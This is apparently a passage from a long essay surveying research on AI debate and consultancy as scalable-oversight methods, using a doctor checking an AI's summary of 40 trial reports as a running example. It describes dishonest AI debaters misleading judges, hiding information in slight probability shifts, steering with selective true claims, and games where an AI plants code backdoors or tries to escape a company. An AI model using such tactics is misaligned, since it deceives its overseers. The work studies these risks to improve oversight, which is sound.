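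This is compatible with the limit that Li and colleagues proved, because they count the opponent's look-ups together with the judge's. Someone has to go through the reports, and in a debate an AI does that work instead of the doctor. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but they consider it infeasible in most cases because the debaters would have to work through every part of the argument. With 40 reports, the debaters can easily do that.

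The argument still relies on the opponent to find the passage that disproves a false claim. When the opponent finds nothing, the doctor learns only that a search has failed. If the opponent catches 95% of these passages, one in 20 false "none" claims gets through. Using two copies of the same model could make this worse. If neither copy connects "raised transaminases" (blood enzymes that can indicate liver injury) with liver damage, they will agree on a false claim and there will be no debate.

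The argument also becomes much weaker outside a small, closed corpus. The claim "No published trial of this drug reports liver damage" covers trials that both AIs may have missed. The opponent can still win by producing a trial that reports liver damage, but if it produces none, either no such trial exists or the search missed it. Even a closed corpus can be too large for the opponent to read in full, so it may still miss a flaw.

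Claims that rest on inference are even harder to check. The review's claim that the drug's effect fades with time is an inference from a comparison of long and short trials. An opponent can find a wrong number in that comparison. But if the writer defends the claim with a long argument about differences between the patients, the error may lie in how the steps fit together, and the opponent can't expose it by quoting a passage. Obfuscation is then as much of a risk as it was in the physics debates.

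Ambiguous wording is a problem even when everyone can see the passage. Suppose the opponent quotes a report of raised liver enzymes, and the writer replies that "liver damage" meant liver failure. Elsewhere, the writer might use the broader meaning to reassure the doctor that the drug is harmless to the liver. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues constantly saw this tactic in debates they ran in 2019 (*Writeup*). A debater would use a phrase in one sense to defend a premise and in another to draw the conclusion.

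Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater may question an earlier copy of its opponent and quote the answers to the judge. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, but the debater has already counted 5 in another range. If the range excludes 5, the only prime in it is 7. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which objection is coming, so the honest debater can then attack whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false.

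For the review, the opponent could ask early whether raised enzymes count as liver damage. This would stop the writer from changing the definition later. It wouldn't settle which definition the doctor should use, and two careful doctors might disagree about that after reading the same passage.

### Doing without the opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They ask what a judge can do with a single untrusted AI and a few queries to a person or a database. One of their methods works when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the underlying answers were wrong, so the judge can rely on spot checks. If the conclusion would hold with a tenth of the answers wrong, their most efficient protocol for this case needs on the order of ten checks,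 however many answers there are.

Their other answer turns the database into a polynomial, a formula that spreads each entry across many values. The judge then needs only one query, even for conclusions that depend on every entry. But the query generally asks for a value that isn't in the original database, so the judge couldn't find it by opening a report at the right page. Someone the judge trusts would have to compute it from the whole database.

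Without this kind of structure, one adviser isn't enough for some problems. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this and explain that if a conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. The review's "none" claim depends on every answer in this way.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also uses a single adviser, but allows for mistakes by the person checking. The person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, however persuasively the AI argues for it. In one example, a conference organizer tests an AI's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by checking requirements picked at random. If there are 40 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 1-in-40 chance of finding it. The organizer would need 119 independent checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, so checking all 40 requirements would be quicker.

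More checks also give a correct schedule more chances to be wrongly rejected. If the organizer wrongly rejects 1% of correct entries, a correct schedule would pass all 119 checks only about 30% of the time. An opponent that had found the conflict could name it, and the organizer could confirm it with one check. This is the main advantage of a second AI over random checks for claims that a single exception can disprove.

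### Accurate debaters who steer the judge

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has several ways to win. It can choose which true claims to present, how to order them and how to frame them, and it can make these choices to serve an aim besides winning.

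They show this with the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgements. At each step an AI reports a probability, and the judge tolerates small errors. The AI can shift its reports slightly up or down to reveal something about a hidden fact unrelated to the question. These shifts don't change who wins, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for reports that keep leaning the same way over several rounds. This limits the shifts but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that the debate reveals nothing else.

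The mathematics measures how much someone could learn from the record of the debate, but a doctor reading that record might not notice the signal at all. More broadly, an AI could mislead the doctor through its choice of true claims. In a debate about liver damage, it could answer every challenge accurately while always choosing passages that also mention how much better the patients felt. The doctor would reach the right verdict on liver damage but might think too highly of the drug.

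Barnes and Christiano had already seen debaters mislead judges with individually correct claims. To each round, they added a question about which answer the claims support as a whole, so an honest debater could challenge a false impression directly. This helps when the false impression concerns the question under debate. But in the liver debate, the opponent would have no reason to correct the doctor's view of how well the drug relieves pain, because doing so wouldn't help it win.

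## Experiments with debates about a hidden text

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misreads a passage. To test debate with real people and models, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer alone but whose answers the researchers know. They get these questions from long stories. Two debaters who have read a story argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the story picks an answer.

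Julian Michael explains the reasoning in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Nobody can grade answers that are beyond every human expert, so researchers test whether a method lets non-experts perform as well as experts. If it does, experts using the same method might be able to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In these experiments, an expert is someone who has read the story.

Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them old science-fiction stories. A question counts as hard if most people got it wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text, but everyone with unlimited time got it right. Each question has four possible answers, but for a debate researchers usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

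In most of the experiments, software also compares the debaters' quotations with the story and marks exact matches. A debater therefore can't pass off an invented sentence as part of the story, but can still lie about what the story means.

### Passages helped and arguments did not

The first two studies found no benefit from debate. For one of them, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to read the stories. Each writer argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and picked one to three passages as support. Half the arguments defended the wrong answer, and writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

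The judges were 194 online workers who could open the story for only 90 seconds. They sometimes had the story alone, sometimes the story and the writers' passages, and sometimes the story, the passages and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not help.

The two arguments in this study didn't respond to each other, which might explain why they didn't help. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired more writers to rebut them. They also chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and the passages. With the arguments they answered 72.8% correctly, and after reading the rebuttals 72.2%, a difference small enough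 to be chance.

Changing the scoring reduced wrong answers more than the debate did. When the new scoring made it worthwhile for judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell from between 17% and 21% of the total to about 13%, with or without arguments. But judges also abstained on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions, up from about 7%.

These studies show that written arguments add little for a judge who already has the best passages for each side and can look around in the story. People often cite the studies as failures of debate, and they are right about the arguments. But even the judges who saw no arguments had passages picked out by writers on opposite sides, which is part of what a debate provides. The studies also show that these passages help, which is good news for anyone who wants to oversee AI text with pointers.

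### A judge who never sees the story

Michael and colleagues didn't let judges read any of the story themselves, and let the debaters respond to each other and to the judge's questions. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge then gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to accept a penalty for another round. The researchers left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, so a debater could rarely win with a single quotation.

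The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks with a single consultant, to find out what the second debater adds. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge didn't know which. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge saw about as much text either way.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that consultancy has the same structure as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The doctor reading the AI's review of 40 trials is in that position, although a good AI would argue for the wrong answer much less than half the time. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of training a model on human ratings.

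| Who advised the judge | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4, in 2023 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

With human debaters, the 10-point gain was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The judges could hardly have reached 100%, because some of QuALITY's official answers are doubtful. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the stories, how defensible each official answer was, and estimated a ceiling of 92.5%.

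Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0. They revealed 3.5% of the story, while the human consultants revealed 5.8%. The judges did worse in consultancies despite seeing more of the text, because one side had chosen everything they saw.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Those consultants could quote the story accurately but leave out the passages that would have exposed them, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't know what to ask for. An opposing debater would have had every reason to quote those passages.

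Debate produced different mistakes. In 46% of its wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important piece of evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest side. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. These percentages are rough because each of the two human conditions had only about 25 wrong verdicts.

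Consultancy looks even worse on the judges' stated probabilities than on its 74% accuracy. The scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily and subtracted 0.05 points for each extra round. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges in consultancies were too often confident in a wrong answer, and they would have scored better by giving both answers 50% without hearing the consultant. The deduction for extra rounds doesn't fully explain this, since it lowered their average by at most 0.2 points.

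Even with debate, judges gave up some accuracy to save time. A session was about 1,000 words long, a fifth of the length of a typical story. The judges were wrong 16% of the time, about twice the estimated 7.5% error rate for someone who had read the whole story.

Michael and colleagues detected no gain from debate when GPT-4 was the debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates had already appeared. GPT-4 was also bad at lying, since when it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% if it argued for the right one. An opponent can't add much by exposing lies that the judge already sees through. GPT-4 is a model from 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models would debate.

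### The first AI debaters that helped

The same year, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reported small gains from training versions of Claude 2 to debate and to judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. On 500 questions held out from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the wording of the answers gave hints or the model had seen these public-domain stories before.

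*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported a clearer result. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate over three rounds. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Both GPT-4-Turbo and people judged the debates.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
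|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The human accuracy figure for the full text comes from QuALITY's own readers, and Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better on the questions selected for their experiment. The model's 92.5% matches the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated only by coincidence. Debate brought human judges close to the accuracy of people who had read the story, while the AI judge closed a little over 60% of the gap. In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

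The AI figures are out of date, since GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old. A current model would probably be better both at arguing for either side and at judging, but the table doesn't show which improvement would matter more.

Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters of varying skill and found that the more persuasive ones led an AI judge to the right answer more often. More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. The debate result suggests that more capable AIs need not make debate less reliable, which matters to a supervisor dealing with writers who are trying to mislead. But Khan and colleagues warn that their models had been trained to be helpful and honest, so the finding may not apply to models that deceive on purpose.

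Their AI judge may also have exaggerated the contrast. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. They trained a less gullible judge and trained a small Llama 3 model to debate in front of it. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to win had no clear effect on accuracy.

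The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had a fairly good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. The doctor could use debate the same way, accepting the verdicts that seem clear and using the time saved to read the reports for the others. High confidence was less reliable in the study by Michael and colleagues, where judges who were at least 95% confident in a human debate were right 88% of the time.

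The quotation checker contributed a lot to the judge's accuracy in these debates. Software marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only the verified ones. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, the AI judge became less accurate, because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments instead and kept only the quotations, the judge did better than when it had both.

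They expect useful forms of debate to depend on evidence the judge can verify, since a debater could otherwise make up a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

### Finding evidence or judging it

If quotations alone work better than quotations with arguments, debate may help only because the debaters search a long text that the judge can't read. Its inventors hoped it would help because debaters would expose each other's bad reasoning.

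Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) raise this objection in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They write that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gains come from "evidence retrieval rather than better verification". In their own tests on code and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem, debate helped with three of five pairs of models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also describes earlier results as mixed and says that debate has no consistent advantage when the judge and the debaters have the same information.

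Comparing the experiments with hidden and visible texts doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the text. Parrish and colleagues gave judges the story and used arguments written in advance, while Michael and colleagues hid the story and let debaters respond to the judge over several rounds. Either difference could explain why only the second group found a benefit. The AI judge that scored 92.5% in the experiments by Khan and colleagues read the text without a debate, so its score shows how much access to the text helps, but not what a debate would add.

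Arnesen and colleagues provide better evidence, because they separated the parts of a debate while keeping the task the same:

| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could respond to the other | 77% |

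Debate was nine points more accurate than ordinary consultancy, and seven of those points appeared before any rebuttal. One-round debates, which had no rebuttals, were also as accurate as two-round debates. Most of the benefit came from hearing the case for both answers and comparing them.

Rebuttal may still matter with better debaters. The debaters here were small models, and Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judge ignored good rebuttals or the debaters hardly produced any. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words as before, which fits the idea that quotations won debates.

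The objection is serious for anyone who hopes debate will let people supervise an AI that reasons better than they do, because a judge who lacks the skill to follow a proof doesn't gain it by seeing more of the proof.

But the doctor's problem is largely that most of the pages are unread, so help with finding evidence is useful in itself. Hidden and visible texts also differ only in degree. In five minutes, someone reading 240 words a minute gets through about a quarter of a 5,000-word story, but only 0.5% of the 40 trial reports. Parrish and colleagues' judges could find their way around the story with the help of a few highlighted passages. With a few minutes per claim, the doctor is much closer to the position of the judges who saw only what the debaters showed them.

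The experiments don't show how well the savings in reading would hold up with more text, because the stories were all of similar length. The debates revealed 3.5% of each story, or about 175 words. If a debate about the 40 reports also needed 3.5% of the text, the doctor would have to read 8,400 words of quotations, which would take 35 minutes for a single question. If it needed only about 175 words, as it might when one passage answers the question, the doctor could read them in under a minute. Khan and colleagues also leave open whether their method would work if debaters had to draw on much more evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

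If the main benefit of debate is evidence from both sides, the doctor might not need a full debate. One AI could list the passages that best support a claim and another the passages that count most against it, with little or no argument from either. This would take less work and reduce the risk of persuasive prose misleading the doctor. The search for passages against the claim would still be necessary, since the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment deceived the judges even though they quoted plenty of text.

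Lists of quotations will not settle every question. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen quotations badly in 67% of them, which a better search could fix. But in 26% the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations at all, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. (A single debate could have several of these problems.) In the last two kinds of debate, the judge needs someone to explain how the passages fit together and has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

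### What persuasion can do with the same facts

That decision can be hard in detective stories, because the clues are open to competing interpretations. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters accuse two different suspects in stories with a known culprit. Both sides had the same facts and were told not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to include a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Sometimes that side was accusing the true culprit, and sometimes an innocent suspect.

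Each of 369 people read one debate without having read the story. On average, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The opponent's speeches stayed the same in both versions, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Liu and colleagues had also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The result shows that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but it probably overstates what an average attempt would achieve against an opponent who could respond.

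The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each of the four stories was debated in only one order, so the two in which that side spoke first may just have been easier. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing.

Some of the participants explained their verdicts in writing. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. These figures don't show that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help. The physical evidence may have pointed to the real culprit in most of these stories, so participants who had chosen the wrong suspect would have had less of it to mention.

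### When the judge can check a few facts

A judge worried about being misled could try to check what the debaters say. One researcher tested this in 2026 by having two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate 106 questions about page-long descriptions of three invented worlds. The honest copy defended the right answer and the dishonest one a plausible wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement. This fact-checker was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

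The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. The percentages below for up to five questions all come from the same 318 debates.

| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a little checking than with none. With the 70B judge, the dishonest side won 6 debates when the judge could ask no questions and 30 when it could ask two. The dishonest side won none of the 39 debates with twenty questions, but that is a small sample. If the true rate were still the 5.3% seen with five questions, 39 independent debates would produce no dishonest wins about 12% of the time.

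The researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main causes. One was bad fact-checks, which accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", and the judge held this against the honest debater, whose claim was at least roughly right.

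A pointer would probably have prevented that mistake. If the fact-checker had returned the sentence about the penalty with its verdict, the judge could have seen that the payment was real and that only the detail about a dispute was missing. With only a one-word reply, the judge had to decide whether to trust another model's support judgement (its decision about whether a passage supports a claim) without seeing the passage.

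The other cause, true but irrelevant facts, accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. The judge would pick such a fact from the dishonest debater's speech, get a correct "yes" from the fact-checker, and conclude that the dishonest side had the better case. The larger judge made this error less often, so better models may mostly avoid it, but people also tend to trust a speaker after confirming something the speaker said.

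A pointer wouldn't help here, because the check had already given the right result. Suppose the review says that the drug's effect fades with time and lists the length of each trial as support. The doctor could look up two of those lengths, find both correct, and become more confident in the conclusion, even though it depends on how much the patients improved.

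## The same methods on source questions and on reasoning questions

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI tried debates about texts in which the debaters had the whole text and the judge saw only limited quotations. They then switched to *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. They said the puzzles depend on concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, which they thought debate would eventually have to handle.

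The debates were meant to let judges find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes of reading. The early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on one. A dishonest debater could break a problem down in the wrong way and still make only true claims within that framework.

The team also had trouble with a question about how a slinky, a toy made of a loose spring, behaves. Videos clearly showed the answer, but nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation. They wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem, so this one didn't suit them. But for a supervisor who only needs the right answer, a video would have been excellent evidence. The team was deliberately avoiding questions that someone could settle just by looking, which are the ones where sources should help most.

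### Gains with a hidden text and with everything visible

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used the same methods on questions with and without a hidden text. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and every question had two possible answers.

In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see: a story from QuALITY, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a very hard science question. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered school mathematics with solutions written as code, formal logic, general academic knowledge, questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth task used college-level questions with images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

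Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing in the main experiments, over three rounds. Four models, all now long out of date, served as judges, and three of them were weaker than the debaters.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could see everything. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. A harder test is whether judges did better with a debate than when they answered the question alone, without any hidden text:

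| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Everything visible, no images | Everything visible, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse | No clear difference (*p* = 0.11) |

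GPT-3.5 was the only judge that gained from debate when everything was visible, and with this many comparisons that gain (*p* = 0.037) could easily be luck. The image questions are weak evidence about skill gaps, because the only judge that could see images was the same model as the debaters.

Debate seems to help with source questions and to do little for reasoning questions, but this doesn't show that source questions are easier to oversee, because the judges' accuracy differs before debate. A judge who hasn't seen the story is mostly guessing, while a judge with a maths problem can try to solve it. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 50% to 75% on stories and from 80% to 82% on maths. A supervisor would still get 25% of the story verdicts wrong, compared with 18% of the maths verdicts.

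For the hidden-text tasks, Kenton and colleagues also let the judges read the text and answer without a debate. All four judges did best this way, so debate recovered only part of what they lost when the researchers hid the text. Hiding a short article from a model is rather artificial, since the model could read it in seconds, but the doctor's unread trial reports are a real obstacle because they would take 17 hours to read.

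The science questions allow the closest comparison because they appear both with and without a hidden text, while the subject and answer format stay the same. But the hidden text explained the right answer, so one debater had to argue against its own source. Trial reports rarely explain the right answer so clearly. The main analysis also pools these questions with the other tasks in each group instead of comparing the two versions directly.

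Kenton and colleagues didn't hold debates in front of judges who had also read the hidden text. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from finding passages and how much from arguing about them.

### An adviser that chooses its own side

A real AI adviser would normally give the answer it thinks is right, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant was assigned the answer the model would have chosen. The model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible ones without images and 71% of those with images.

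A lone consultant convinced judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges became much better at spotting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy on the hidden-text questions was higher without the opponent. This can happen because a judge who believes everything an 88%-accurate adviser says will also be right 88% of the time. However, that judge will never catch the adviser's mistakes, which is the purpose of having a supervisor.

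So the doctor's best method depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. If only one claim in a hundred is false, an opponent that often casts doubt on true claims could catch the false one and still lower the doctor's overall accuracy.

### Hidden facts without a document

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how oversight changes as models become more capable. They rated each model using Elo, a chess rating system that converts a rating difference into an expected win rate. Their debates used 20 questions from each of four collections that Kenton and colleagues had also used.

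On the QuALITY stories, the logic problems and the questions about common falsehoods, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading a judge. On the Wikipedia questions, capability made little difference to judging or persuading. The results therefore didn't divide into source questions and reasoning questions, since only one of the two hidden-text tasks, QuALITY, followed the same pattern as the two visible tasks. The sample was small, though, with twenty questions from each collection.

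Engels and colleagues also ran three other games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly their enemy.
- In Backdoor Code, one AI plants a hidden fault in a program and another inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while another tries to stop it.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI rated 400 points above the first overseer, a gap at which the weaker player would normally win about one game in 11. The estimates allow for oversight in stages, where each AI that passes helps to oversee a stronger one. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

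Nearly all of debate's large lead over the other games could come from having only two possible answers. A judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time, whereas random players in the other games almost never win, as Engels and colleagues point out.

The villagers in Mafia have an information gap, since they lack only the enemy's identity, but no player can show them a document that proves it. The doctor has an advantage over them because someone can show the doctor the relevant page in the report of trial 12.

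### When the judge already has the evidence

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, all from tasks where the judge could see everything. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the objection. A better search for quotations might have prevented many of the human errors that Khan and colleagues studied, but it wouldn't help a judge that already had the right objection and didn't understand it.

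The other 12 debates were about common falsehoods. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient interpretation. Only one was impossible to judge without outside evidence.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied more closely when an objection helps. One AI answered either a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzle, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a grid. A critic, a copy of the same AI, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy, in which the first AI defended its answer without a critic. Neither AI had to argue for an assigned answer.

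The score below, macro-F1, averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
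| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, mainly because it did better without the critic.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Being better at checking answers than at producing them wasn't enough, because the debaters in all five pairs had that advantage.

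The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the program did not contain, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

These results are encouraging for skill gaps, but five pairs are too few to establish the explanation. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell which one mattered. The successful pairs were also the most capable.

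I am also not sure how much the checking contributed to the judges' accuracy. In the three successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. Checking would matter much more if the critic were trying to deceive the judge, but these critics were not instructed to do that.

### Why one objection may be enough

Removing the later rounds of argument made almost no difference in the three successful pairs. The judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers whether they saw only the critic's opening message or the full exchange. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant change when they cut their debates from three rounds to one, including on the hidden-text questions.

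A programming problem from the forum post shows why one message can be enough. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The AI's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program.

The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, for example, the whole tree has size 3 and the two end points have size 1 each, which gives 5, so the program would accept an impossible request for a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program, without having to find the bug or write a correct program itself. Further speeches could hardly have made the error clearer.

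When debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers that they rejected stayed roughly the same. This improvement would be especially useful to developers who train models on the judges' verdicts, since accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake.

But refuting an argument doesn't always refute its conclusion. Elasky and colleagues also tried debates about olympiad mathematics, where the judge had to assess only the final answer. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could find a real error in the working even when the answer was correct.

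Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts. Later rounds might still help in training, for example by teaching debaters to make more precise objections.

### Contested claims about science

People judging public disputes about science often lack information and expertise, and hold strong prior opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The AI advisers, all copies of GPT-4o, could cite reference sources that the judges couldn't see.

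| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views, at 15.2 percentage points, than for sceptical judges. But debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, and the advantages differed because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate. Among sceptical judges, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. In the published version, which adds claims about climate change, debate's overall advantage was 4 to 10 points.

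When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, but still not very useful. Their confidence scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

These results are weaker than the 88% accuracy of human judges in the story debates run by Khan and colleagues. We can't attribute the gap to subject matter alone, since the debaters, judges and questions also differed. But subject matter may have contributed, because a doctor reading about a well-known drug may already have an opinion to defend, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story.

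### Judgements that no passage can settle

Research proposals are even harder to judge, because someone can read every word and still not know which project is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers.

The researchers often disagreed with each other. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and rose to 68% for judgements they were strongly confident about after discussion. The final test kept only the 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, for which estimated human agreement was 77%.

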